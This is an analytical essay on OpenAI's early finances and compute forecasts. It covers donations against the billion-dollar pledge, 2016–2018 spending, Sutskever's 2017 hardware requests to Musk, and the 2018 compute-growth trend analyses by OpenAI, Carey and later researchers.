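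Most of the billion dollars pledged never arrived. OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) gives a total of $137 million in cash, or about 14% of the pledge. OpenAI's tax returns, summarised in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, show a similar total of $133 million in contributions from 2016 to 2021.

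Musk disputes the reason for the shortfall more than the amount. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes heated exchanges at the trial of his lawsuit, when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had backed off his commitment. According to *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), a report from the same trial, Musk conceded that he had mentioned the billion and had given $38 million. He said he stopped giving because he lost faith in the mission.

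OpenAI also received computing credits and discounts. By its own count, these came to $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google. If the discounts were worth their list value to OpenAI, this support added over $100 million to the cash and brought the total to about a quarter of the pledge. Cloud companies were therefore among the lab's largest supporters while it was still a pure nonprofit.

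Even the cash was less secure than the announcement suggested. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that when OpenAI applied for tax exemption in 2016, its assets included a $10 million loan from Altman. OpenAI's tax return for that year lists a non-cash gift of $3,784,637, valued at "loan balance", and an interest expense of $34,637. Those figures are consistent with a lender forgiving $3.75 million plus interest. Altman is the obvious candidate, though the return doesn't name the donor. In 2017 a donor pledged $20 million that, according to OpenAI's *Schedule O*, didn't arrive until 2018.

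### What OpenAI spent

ProPublica's summaries do not list computing separately. Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax data, lists OpenAI's cloud computing spending for 2016. The 2017 figure is the one usually quoted for that year.

| | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $13.8 million | $33.2 million |
| Total expenses | $11.2 million | $28.7 million |
| Salaries and wages | $6.7 million (59%) | $14.6 million (51%) |
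| Cloud computing | $2.3 million (21%) | $7.9 million (28%) |

In its first full year, OpenAI spent nearly three times as much on salaries as on cloud computing. Sutskever's pay ($1.9 million) and Goodfellow's ($808,000) together exceeded the cloud bill. This spending matched the founders' stated plan to put people first.

These figures understate how much computing OpenAI used, because they record what it paid after discounts. Under Microsoft's first terms, each dollar would have bought six dollars' worth of computing at list price. OpenAI also bought about $566,000 of equipment in 2016, some of which may have been computers. Nvidia gave it a DGX-1, a small supercomputer for AI research.

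Year-to-year changes in spending were a better warning than the totals. Cloud spending rose 3.4-fold from 2016 to 2017, while salaries rose 2.2-fold. By 2018, salaries were only 26% of the $51.5 million in total expenses, though not all of the rest went to computing.

OpenAI spent $91 million from 2016 to 2018, so the $100 million that Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise would have covered those three years. It spent only 4% of the pledged $1 billion in its first two years, consistent with its public statement. The founders had a workable budget for a small research lab, but Altman had told Musk that the mission was to create the first general AI, and nobody had estimated what that would take.

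### An oversight or a reasonable view

The founders arguably overlooked a cost they could have projected from published papers. They planned to compete with Google for decades, if necessary, so they might have been expected to spend an afternoon on the calculation, especially since their research director couldn't tell whether existing computers were fast enough.

OpenAI's own explanation, published in December 2024, is that its leaders thought in the early days that progress relied on key ideas from top researchers "and that supercomputing clusters were less important". This account needs some caution because OpenAI was fighting Musk in court and preparing to give investors more conventional shares at the time, and it helped the company in both efforts to say that the need for capital had come as a surprise.

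But the account matches what Sutskever wrote in 2016 almost word for word. He may also have had reasons to play down hardware, since he was reassuring a donor worried about DeepMind's resources. The spending is stronger evidence, because people who secretly expected computing to dominate their costs would probably not have paid two researchers more than their whole cloud bill.

It was also reasonable for the founders to expect staff to be their main expense. Adding chips brought diminishing returns at the time, so a bigger cluster didn't reliably allow a bigger model. DeepMind, the competitor OpenAI feared most, was spending most of its money on staff, and the founders could see what it and Google were offering researchers.

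The second explanation therefore fits the evidence better, at least as an account of what the founders believed. It doesn't fully excuse them, because someone who thinks ideas matter most can still estimate what the computing will cost. But that estimate would have been reassuring, since even the high end of a careful projection for 2023 was a small fraction of a billion dollars.

The projection would have been far too low. GPT-4's $800 million of hardware alone would have used most of the pledge, even if the donors had paid it in full.

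The founders could still have prepared for being wrong. Sutskever's doubt about the speed of computers was a reason to ask what the lab would do if it needed ten or a hundred times as much money. They could have sought a binding pledge, since evidently nothing obliged the donors to pay most of what they had promised. They could also have chosen a legal form that allowed OpenAI to raise money from investors, and written the rules for doing so in advance, while it needed little money and could bargain hard.

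Musk did suggest a different legal form. When Altman described the planned nonprofit, Musk replied on 20 November 2015 that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company that can sell shares. OpenAI (2024) cited this email first in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* when arguing that he had questioned the nonprofit from the beginning.

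Musk had suggested an ordinary company in an email, but his stated reason was that researchers would draw a salary from the nonprofit while holding stock in YC, which he thought "muddies the alignment of incentives". He did not mention compute or a need for investors. Two days later he offered to cover any shortfall in a billion-dollar donation himself, and on 8 December he drafted an opening for the announcement that praised OpenAI for being "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". An ordinary company could have raised money more easily when costs rose, but it would also have exposed the lab to investors' demands sooner. Musk's email is not evidence that he foresaw either effect.

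## 2017: OpenAI's leaders conclude that they need billions

In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk in an email that computer clusters mattered less than ideas. In July 2017, he wrote to Musk that "no amount of cleverness" would produce AGI if computers were too slow, and that OpenAI might need close to $10 billion of hardware. Between those two emails, researchers at several companies learned to use hundreds of chips on one experiment, and OpenAI saw how this affected a program that played a video game.

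### Many chips on one run

At each training step, a model processes a batch of examples and adjusts its parameters. To share the work, researchers split the batch among chips, which combine their results before the next step. With small batches, each chip quickly finishes its part and waits for the others. Bigger batches keep the chips busy, but before 2017 they tended to produce less accurate models.

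A lab with a large cluster could therefore run many experiments at once, but it couldn't run one much larger experiment in a reasonable time. In an update to Musk on 12 June 2017, which OpenAI later published, Sutskever argued that this was why academic labs had been able to compete with Google. Google could run more experiments, but he thought this didn't help much, because 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly.

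Facebook's researchers overcame this limit for image recognition. They trained a version of ResNet on 256 GPUs in about an hour, using batches of 8,192 images instead of the usual 256 and making each adjustment proportionally larger. Sutskever described the speedup as near-linear, meaning that doubling the number of chips almost halved the training time. He noted that the speedup required a specially configured cluster with fast connections.

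Google's Neural Architecture Search, the project that ran 800 GPUs for 28 days, used them for many small experiments. A program proposed designs for small image classifiers, trained them, and used their scores to propose better designs. At $1 to $2 per GPU-hour, the search would have cost roughly $0.5 million to $1.1 million. Sutskever probably had this project in mind when he wrote that Google had used a hundred times the typical compute on a job that usually takes a lot of researchers' time. The project doesn't fit his argument about big experiments very well, but it did show that a rich company could replace some of its researchers' work with computing.

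Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, was easier to spread across machines. A program that learns a game by playing against itself creates its own training data, and separate games can run on separate processors. OpenAI was doing this with Dota 2, a video game played by two teams of five. By June each of its experiments used more than 1,000 processor cores, even though the program played only a simplified one-against-one version and its neural networks were very small.

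Sutskever estimated that a lab could now use hundreds of GPUs and hundreds of ordinary processors to run an experiment 100 times bigger than a single machine could run in about the same time. To compete, a lab needed a cluster at least 10 to 100 times larger than before.

In his July email, he explained why this would affect costs so much. He observed that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. Researchers lose track of experiments that take longer, and they use a bigger model when training takes less time. If the length of a run is fixed, its cost depends on the price of a chip-hour and how many chips can work together. The table shows what a ten-day run would cost at the rental price of $1 to $2 per GPU-hour.

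| GPUs in one run | Where the number comes from | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | the most that Deep Speech 2's makers trained on in 2015 | 3,840 | $3,800–7,700 |
| 256 | Facebook's image-recognition run, 2017 | 61,440 | $61,000–123,000 |
| 5,000 | the cluster Sutskever wanted in July 2017 | 1.2 million | $1.2–2.4 million |
| 100,000 | OpenAI's estimate of all the GPUs at Google Brain, 2017 | 24 million | $24–48 million |

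In 2017 nobody had shown that 5,000 GPUs could work efficiently on one model, let alone 100,000. But if engineers kept finding ways to use more GPUs together, the only limit on the cost of a run would be what a lab could afford.

The ten-day rule didn't last. Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours to train. Finishing in ten days would have required about a million H100s, far more than any cluster had in 2025. Developers evidently came to accept longer runs, which raised costs further.

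### The requests of June and July

The evidence for what OpenAI's leaders believed in 2017 is incomplete, and most of it comes from people with a stake in the legal dispute between Musk and OpenAI. OpenAI published the June and July emails in December 2024, in response to one of Musk's court filings, and blacked out a long passage at the end of the July one. Musk's side was selective too. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) describes how his lawyers used a private journal that Brockman kept in 2017, including a line wondering how he could make a billion dollars.

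According to OpenAI, its leaders' calculations in early 2017 already indicated that it would need billions of dollars, but none of those calculations is public. The emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* skip from September 2016 to June 2017, and the first figure in the billions appears in July. The leaders may well have done the calculations when they say they did, but the emails confirm the conclusion only from that summer onwards.

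In the June update, Sutskever asked for ten times as many GPUs within one to two months. He wrote that without them, OpenAI couldn't complete its projects "even in theory". He was talking about current projects, not AGI. OpenAI would need more compute just to win the one-against-one version of Dota, and the full game would take experiments at least ten times larger. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure compute was not a constraint.

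In a much more ambitious email on 12 July, titled "The business of building AGI", Sutskever wanted to expand the cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. This would cost up to $12 million in capital spending, or about $2,700 for each additional GPU, and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. The total of $17–18 million would have been more than twice what OpenAI paid for cloud computing in 2017, and over half of what donors gave it that year.

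Even then OpenAI would have been far behind. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, had around 100,000 GPUs, and that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. He believed that DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo alone. These were a competitor's guesses, but they explain the urgency at OpenAI, which had 600 GPUs.

He also wanted "an overwhelming hardware advantage". One possible way to get it was exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a startup whose design he thought was far ahead of its rivals' designs. The next day Brockman and Musk discussed a merger with Cerebras. Part of the money OpenAI sought in 2017 was therefore for owning a chip company, a plan it could have dropped without giving up large training runs.

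Sutskever still thought ideas mattered. He wrote that AI was no more a hardware game than physics is a particle accelerator game, and he listed several key ideas that were still missing. He planned to grow OpenAI from 55 people to 200 by January 2020 because it was short of smart people to try things out. But he now thought that researchers would find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware to test them in 7 to 10 days. He thought slow computers might explain every past failure to build AI.

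He had reason to make the case strongly, since he was writing to Musk, OpenAI's main donor, and told him that funding was the biggest thing outside the lab's control. Like his reassuring email of 2016, this one was probably slanted to influence what Musk did. The June update is better evidence of a real change of mind, because it describes what OpenAI's own experiments were using and what they lacked.

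### The Dota match and the first fundraising target

At the 2026 trial, Brockman described how the Dota project had changed his expectations. Lopatto and Lawler (2026), reporting for The Verge, quote him as saying that the first bot trained on 16 processor cores, and that the team doubled the number of cores every week and the bot became twice as good each time. "We kept increasing the scale, thinking this would peter out, but it never did," he said.

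It's hard to say what "twice as good" means for a game-playing program, and Brockman was remembering events from nine years earlier, but his story fits the emails. Six doublings turn 16 cores into 1,024, which matches the 1,000 or more that Sutskever reported in June. Sutskever also reported then that adding more computing was still improving the bot's performance.

On 11 August 2017 the bot beat a top professional on a livestream from a tournament in Seattle. That night, Musk wrote to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, calling the win "the triggering event" and saying it was time for OpenAI's next step.

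Altman testified that right after the win, Musk said they had to "figure out how to get way more capital", according to an Associated Press report on the trial carried by WTOP. Sutskever testified that "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer", because the brain is a big computer, with a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion connections between them. Moravec and Kurzweil had made this argument long before, but they expected to wait until a computer as powerful as a brain became cheap, while Sutskever wanted to buy one early.

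The emails show that OpenAI's leaders were discussing whether to create a company to raise money before the Dota win, although Sutskever, according to WTOP, said that the win began that discussion. By 13 July Brockman, Sutskever and Musk already doubted that a nonprofit was still the right structure, and on 20 July Sutskever listed designing a for-profit one among the next tasks. Both requests for GPUs also came before the match. The victory seems to have made Musk act on a conclusion that the others had reached over the previous two months.

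The match was also weak evidence about AGI. It showed that one program kept improving with more compute, in a simplified game with clear rules and unlimited practice. To justify a $10 billion computer, Sutskever also needed his argument about the brain, or something like it.

By the end of August the amounts under discussion had grown again. On 28 August Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, sent Musk her notes on a conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. The two men wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the start, because they thought the data centre they needed would cost that much by itself. Zilis concluded that an initial raise of $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy them. She was summarising what she called a "random walk of a conversation", so the range shouldn't be read as a budget.

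Still, $100 million for a data centre was more than eight times the capital spending Sutskever had proposed six weeks earlier. At the price he used in July, that money would have bought about 37,000 GPUs, roughly twice as many as he thought Facebook had. It's unclear from the notes whether the data centre would have used ordinary GPUs or custom chips.

### How the July forecast turned out

Sutskever made three claims about cost that can be checked. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, deep learning hardware to become ten times faster each year for four to five years, and AGI to require less than $10 billion of hardware.

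He was right about spending. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026), Brockman puts OpenAI's computing costs at roughly $30 million in 2017 and an expected $50 billion in 2026, which is about 2.3-fold growth a year. The 2017 figure doesn't match OpenAI's tax return for that year, which lists only $7.9 million for cloud computing and $28.7 million in total expenses. Brockman may have counted discounted computing at its full price, or remembered the total budget instead. Starting from $7.9 million, growth is about 2.6-fold a year. Both rates are close to the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues found in the cost of single training runs.

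Sutskever didn't give a growth rate, so his prediction was hard to get wrong. But if the $12 million for hardware in his July budget had grown 2.4-fold a year from 2017, it would have reached $5.5 billion in 2024, close to the $5 billion or so that Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on research compute that year. The match is partly luck, since the first figure is for buying hardware and the second is mostly for renting it, and nobody had measured the 2.4-fold rate in 2017. Still, it shows that a lab asking for $12 million could reach billions within a decade without any sudden jump in its growth.

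His claim about hardware was badly wrong. Tenfold improvement each year would have made hardware 10,000 to 100,000 times faster by 2021 or 2022. At the 32% a year that Epoch AI measured for GPUs up to 2021, price-performance improves only three- to fourfold in that time. Even at the 49% a year that Epoch reports since 2023, it would improve five- to sevenfold.

Sutskever wrote about speed rather than price, but the claim doesn't hold for speed either. Nvidia's V100, announced in May 2017, had a peak of 125 teraFLOP/s, and its H100 of 2022 reached about 990, eight times as much. The V100 was about six times faster than its predecessor at the same kind of arithmetic, so he may have mistaken one large jump for a trend. The reason he gave was that companies were building new chips to exploit how easily neural networks split into parallel calculations. Companies did build such chips, but the gains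 were much smaller than he expected.

If Sutskever set the $10 billion ceiling on the assumption that hardware would become 10,000 times cheaper, he was thinking of as much computing as $100 trillion would have bought at 2017 prices. That is far more than $10 billion has ever bought, so the dollar figure would have been close to the truth mostly by luck. He may instead have used 2017 prices, or picked a sum that a very large project could plausibly raise.

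The $10 billion ceiling is also vague, since it could refer to one cluster or to all the hardware that OpenAI would buy along the way. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million, but the $50 billion that OpenAI is expected to spend on compute in 2026 is five times the ceiling. The Standard's *OpenAI projects US50 billion spending on computing power this year Brockman says* (2026) also reports that OpenAI is aiming for about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030. These totals include serving hundreds of millions of users, which Sutskever wasn't trying to estimate. But spending on research compute alone was about half the ceiling in 2024, so the cumulative total would have passed $10 billion by the end of 2025 even if annual spending hadn't grown.

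Whether AGI exists yet barely affects this comparison. According to Lopatto and Lawler, Brockman told the court in May 2026 that OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI. In September he declared that the "AGI era" had arrived, though Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*, noted that major questions remained. By then OpenAI had already spent more than $10 billion on research compute, and the total will be higher if AGI has not yet arrived. Sutskever's ceiling could hold only if it applied to a single cluster, or if another developer could build AGI for far less.

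He was too optimistic about other things in the same email. He expected AI to completely solve robotics and consistently win programming competitions within three years, but it had done neither by July 2020. He also promised that OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, by the end of August 2017. Researchers are still working on them. So the email isn't evidence that he was unusually good at forecasting AI, and the $10 billion figure deserves little credit for precision.

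The forecast was right about the order of magnitude. About eighteen months after announcing a lab that they had first planned to fund with $100 million, OpenAI's leaders expected to need billions for hardware. A founder wrote this down and sent it to the lab's main donor, so from July 2017 they couldn't claim that costs on that scale were unforeseeable. Other staff probably heard about it too, since Zilis reported in September that Altman was annoyed by how much Brockman and Sutskever told the whole team about the negotiations. Dario Amodei was working at OpenAI at the time.

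### Could they have worked this out in 2015?

Much of the evidence behind Sutskever's reasoning was available when OpenAI launched. He knew from his own work on AlexNet that an old idea had started working once hardware was fast enough. The training times behind his ten-day rule were in published papers, and estimates of the brain's computing power had existed for decades.

But in 2015 the founders had no good evidence that a lab could turn a large sum into one large training run. A ten-day run on the 16 GPUs that Deep Speech 2 used cost less than $8,000, and a lab with a billion dollars couldn't usefully spend much more on it. It could only run more experiments of the same size, which Sutskever considered a minor advantage. He had good reason to change his mind once a lab could usefully spend more on a single run.

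The founders also hadn't yet seen one of their own systems improve every time they gave it more compute, as the Dota bot later did.

Someone in 2015 could still have calculated in a few minutes what training would cost if engineers solved the communication problem. If 100,000 chips could work on one model, a ten-day run would cost tens of millions of dollars, and a lab would need to run many experiments and own or rent an enormous cluster. Baidu's tests on 128 GPUs showed that companies were already trying to get more chips to work together, and Google had more to gain from success than anyone.

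In 2015, costs in the billions were a foreseeable risk, though not the most likely outcome. Training runs were cheap partly because of an engineering limit that OpenAI's richest competitors were trying to remove, and the founders' plans did not cover what they would do if those competitors succeeded.

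## The 2018 analyses of compute growth

In 2017 only OpenAI's leaders and a few people around them had seen Sutskever's case for spending billions on hardware. In May 2018 OpenAI published data that any reader could use to make a similar case. *AI and compute*, by Dario Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. The post didn't forecast what this growth would cost, but a reader did so within two months.

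### How OpenAI measured the trend

Amodei and Hernandez picked results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough published detail to estimate that compute. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), a later study with far more data, counts 15 systems in Amodei and Hernandez's sample. The first was AlexNet, and the last were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two DeepMind programs from late 2017 that learned board games by playing against themselves.

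Where they could, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations in the network directly. For AlexNet the sum is:

- 1.2 million images × 90 passes through the data × 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image ≈ 8.1 × 10¹⁶ steps
- × 2, because each step is one multiplication and one addition
- × 3, because adjusting the network takes about twice as much work as running it
- ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0056 petaflop/s-days

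OpenAI published a figure of 0.0054 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet, presumably because it rounded its inputs. When a paper didn't describe the network fully, OpenAI estimated compute from the number of chips and the training time, which gives 0.0058 for AlexNet. It usually checked its figures with the people who had built the system.

OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, and errors of that size hardly affect the trend. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 340,000 times as much as AlexNet, a ratio OpenAI rounded to 300,000. If the two estimates were each off by a factor of three in opposite directions, the doubling time over the five years between the systems would still be between roughly 2.8 and 4 months.

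The choice of systems matters more, because fifteen is a small sample and the two systems at the top of the chart came from one company with unusual access to chips. OpenAI also listed important results that had used very little compute. Google's original Transformer, the design behind later language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, while AlphaGo Zero used 20,000 times as much in the same year. So the trend described the projects that used the most compute, and a lab could still do important work without following it.

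People quote the doubling time as either 3.5 or 3.4 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published the day after OpenAI's post, preserves the post's original text. That text gave 3.5 months, compared with 18 months for Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. OpenAI's current text gives 3.4 months, and two years for Moore's law. The original chart caption already gave 3.43 months, so OpenAI seems to have changed its rounding, not its data. Over five years, the growth implied by the two doubling times differs by a factor of only 1.4.

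OpenAI later added ten older systems to its analysis, going back to 1959. Their training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. The fast growth had therefore lasted only about five years when OpenAI first reported it, which was a short record to extrapolate from.

Amodei and Hernandez wrote that better chips had contributed to the growth in compute, but the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were "willing to pay the economic cost of doing so". Most of the growth therefore came from increased spending. They accepted that cost would eventually limit the trend. But they thought the largest runs used hardware that cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Because spending on training could still grow so much, they wrote, it would be "a mistake to be confident this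 trend won't continue in the short term".

### Carey puts a price on it

In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined how long the growth in AI compute would remain affordable. The answer depended on what the largest experiment cost, how fast that cost was growing, and the most that anyone would pay.

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. Demis Hassabis had said that DeepMind trained it on as much as $35 million worth of hardware, which other projects also used. Carey separately calculated that the final run would have cost $35 million at the public price of Google's chips. He guessed that the run cost Google a tenth of that, or about $3 million, and that the whole experiment cost it $3 million to $10 million.

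To estimate how fast the cost of the largest experiment was growing, he started from a roughly tenfold rise in compute each year and allowed for falling prices. Over the long run, computing had become ten times cheaper every 4 years, but that rate had recently slowed to ten times every 12 years. He concluded that the cost was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

He assumed that the most a company could spend on one experiment was $20 billion, about what Amazon and Google each spent a year on research and development. For the US government, he set the limit at $200 billion, or 1% of national income, about the share that the Manhattan Project had taken at its peak. He estimated that companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. If specialised chips made computing a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could last another three or four years,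 or about ten in total.

There is a slip in the middle of this. Carey's first footnote correctly says that compute rises tenfold every 0.969 years, which is 1 ÷ 0.969 = 1.032 tenfold rises a year. To get the growth in cost, he should have subtracted the yearly fall in prices from 1.032. His third footnote subtracts it from 0.969 instead, and so uses a number of years as if it were a number of rises per year. The correct sums are:

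- Slow price falls: 1 ÷ (1.032 − 1/12) ≈ 1.05 years for each tenfold rise in cost
- Fast price falls: 1 ÷ (1.032 − 1/4) ≈ 1.28 years

| | Carey's footnotes | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Time for cost to rise tenfold | 1.13–1.39 years | 1.05–1.28 years |
| From $10 million to $20 billion | 3.7–4.6 years | 3.5–4.2 years |
| From $10 million to $200 billion | 4.9–6.0 years | 4.5–5.5 years |

The correction moves the limits at most six months earlier, so his conclusion still holds. He guessed the starting cost, and using $3 million instead, the likely cost of the final run alone, would move the limits six to eight months later.

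The corrected rates also make OpenAI's trillion-dollar ceiling look much closer. At those rates, hardware worth $5 million in 2018 would have grown to a trillion dollars' worth in less than seven years.

Carey then asked whether the trend would reach any milestone worth paying for before it stopped. One was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, since an equally efficient program could, in theory, learn as much as a person does by adulthood. Using the median of the estimates of the brain's computing power that AI Impacts had collected, he got about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach within 3.5 years. Across the full range of estimates, the requirement ran from 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed, to far more than anyone could buy. Simulating the evolution of the brain was out of reach under all of his assumptions.

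He didn't estimate the cost of the 18-year milestone, but his other numbers imply roughly $5 billion to $18 billion. That range includes the $10 billion ceiling that Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, had given Musk a year earlier. The agreement isn't strong evidence for either figure, since both men relied on comparisons with the brain, but it shows that an outsider could reach the same order of magnitude using public sources.

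Hernandez, one of the two people behind OpenAI's analysis, had discussed its implications with Carey, who estimated what they would cost. Carey thanked Hernandez for discussions that had helped with the post.

### What all that compute had bought

Many readers took OpenAI's chart as a sign that very capable AI would come sooner than they had expected. Ben Garfinkel, Carey's colleague in Oxford, thought the opposite reading was at least as natural, because the chart showed that AI systems had needed much more compute than people had assumed to reach their 2018 capabilities. Each unit of compute must therefore have produced less progress than people had thought.

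If Carey was right that the growth in compute would soon become unaffordable, the main source of progress was about to run out. Garfinkel expected progress to slow and people to be disappointed by how far the field had got by then. He compared AI with the pharmaceutical industry, where research spending has grown exponentially while new drugs arrive at a steady rate, which people regard as bad news.

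Garfinkel conceded that the optimists might have a good reply. If a known amount of compute, perhaps the brain's, were nearly enough for human-like AI, and labs reached it before the money ran out, then faster growth in compute would bring human-like AI sooner. He doubted that anyone could make every step of that argument convincing.

*On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 post responding to both Carey and Garfinkel, addressed the threshold argument. It accepted that the chart should probably make people think less of existing algorithms. But it pointed out that the compute in AI systems might still exceed the brain's before the trend ended, and it favored lower estimates of the brain's computing power, which would be easier to exceed.

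Garfinkel was writing about the speed of progress, and his argument gives a lab little reason to expect lower costs. If a given amount of compute produces less progress than people thought, a lab has to pay more to reach a particular ability. Poor returns keep costs down only if the lab's richest competitors respond by no longer spending, and a lab that meant to keep up with them couldn't count on that.

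### Five more years, or nearly over

OpenAI was less cautious in Washington than in its post. On 26 June 2018, Brockman testified before two subcommittees of the U.S. House of Representatives. He described the 3.5-month doubling and said that OpenAI expected it to continue for five more years, "using only today's proven hardware technologies". He compared the growth to that of a phone battery's life. If a battery that lasts a day had improved as much as compute had since 2012, it would last 800 years, and after five more years of such growth it would last 100 million years.

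The second step in that comparison is a further 125,000-fold increase, about what doubling every 3.5 months gives over five years, so Brockman apparently meant the claim literally. Amodei and Hernandez had warned against being sure that the trend would stop, and Brockman had turned that warning into a prediction that it would continue.

Brockman's prepared text, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, was more careful. He expected the trend to continue but promised only "substantial increases in compute each year for at least the next five years". He attributed the growth to faster computers and better ways of using many at once, and mentioned 45 hardware startups that OpenAI was following. He did not mention the willingness to pay, although OpenAI had named it as a main cause in its own post. Congress therefore heard that compute would grow enormously, but not that somebody would have to find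 billions of dollars for it, a need Brockman had been discussing with Musk since the previous summer.

Carey quoted the spoken version in a footnote and called it a bold prediction. By his figures, companies could not sustain the growth for the full five years, and even a government could sustain it for only about a year longer than companies could.

In July 2019, Jérôme Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook, said in a talk that the growing need for compute was keeping him up at night (VentureBeat, 2019). He believed that companies such as Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford to spend on one experiment. More compute still brought gains, and he expected Facebook to keep increasing its use, but more slowly, because "you cannot keep pace with 10 times a year". He wanted better software and hardware to make up the difference. On the day of the talk, Facebook had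 announced Pluribus, a poker program that could play against top professionals and had cost $150 in cloud computing to train.

Pesenti's view deserves weight because he knew what Facebook was spending and had no obvious reason to understate it. But he and Brockman disagreed less than it seems, because Brockman was talking about what the technology allowed and Pesenti about what companies would pay for. Both expected compute to keep growing, and neither suggested that the largest experiments would get cheaper.

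Meanwhile, almost nobody was checking whether the trend still held. *On AI and Compute* assumed that it did, for lack of good data, and calculated that a project on the trend would cost about $700 million in late 2019. The post judged this feasible for Google, whose research budget was over $20 billion.

### Slower growth in the later data

Researchers who revisited the question in the early 2020s found that growth had slowed, but disagreed about when and by how much.

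In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data. According to Sevilla and colleagues, he found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. (OpenAI's own figures put the ratio at nearly two.) On this view, the doubling time had lengthened from 3.4 months to more than two years, and growth had more or less stopped around the time OpenAI published its analysis.

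Sevilla and colleagues assembled 123 systems and suggested that OpenAI had merged two groups. The compute used to train most models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2010. In late 2015, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo, a few large companies began training models with about a hundred times more compute than the others, and this group then grew more slowly, doubling every 9.9 months. A line drawn through both groups in 2018 looks very steep because it includes the jump from the ordinary models to the expensive ones, which nobody could keep repeating. OpenAI had measured its own period correctly, since the same dataset, restricted to those years and treated as a single trend, gives a doubling time of 3.7 months.

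The researchers were not sure of this division. They had picked out the large models by intuition and justified the choice with a statistical rule afterwards. There were only 16 large models, and the range for the doubling time of their training compute was 7.7 to 17.1 months.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth a year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold | 205,000-fold |
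| Lyzhov | 2018–2020 | over 24 months | under 1.4-fold | under 6-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, most models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold | 1,500-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold | 67-fold |
| Epoch AI's dashboard, leading language models | as of November 2026 | 5.2 months | 5-fold | 3,000-fold |

Based on the last column, a founder in 2018 who accepted OpenAI's figure would have planned for about 3,000 times more growth in compute over five years than one who had guessed the rate for large models.

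Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, repeated Carey's exercise with four more years of data in *AI and Compute: How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* (2022). They priced compute at about $450 per petaflop/s-day, assuming Google's chips ran at full speed, and extended OpenAI's trendline. If the trend had continued, a single training run would have cost $3.5 billion by October 2022, as much as the US government's National Ignition Facility. The cost would have reached $13.25 billion by May 2023, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and exceeded US annual GDP by mid-2026.

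If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, that would delay the last date by only five months. Doubling every two years would delay it by less than a year. The supply of chips would also fall short. Lohn and Musser estimated that by the end of 2025, a training run that kept to the trend would need every GPU in every data centre for three years.

Lohn and Musser suspected that the slowdown had already begun. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, while their trendline called for 20,000. That puts GPT-3 only eight or nine months behind schedule, whereas Lyzhov found that growth had nearly stopped. Both findings can hold because AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend, so growth measured from it looks stalled even though GPT-3 was only months behind the trendline. Extended back to October 2017, the trendline gives roughly 36 petaflop/s-days, about a fiftieth of what AlphaGo Zero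 used.

This also affects Carey's projection, which started from the cost of AlphaGo Zero and then applied the trend line's growth rate. Starting from the line itself would have moved his projected dates about a year and a half later.

Lohn and Musser concluded that AI progress would have to rely more on better algorithms and less on increasing compute, and they advised governments to invest in talent rather than try to outspend rivals. They were right that compute would not keep growing elevenfold a year, but training can become ruinously expensive even with much slower growth. They estimated that a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and about $200 million to train, and questioned whether engineers could coordinate enough chips. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days.

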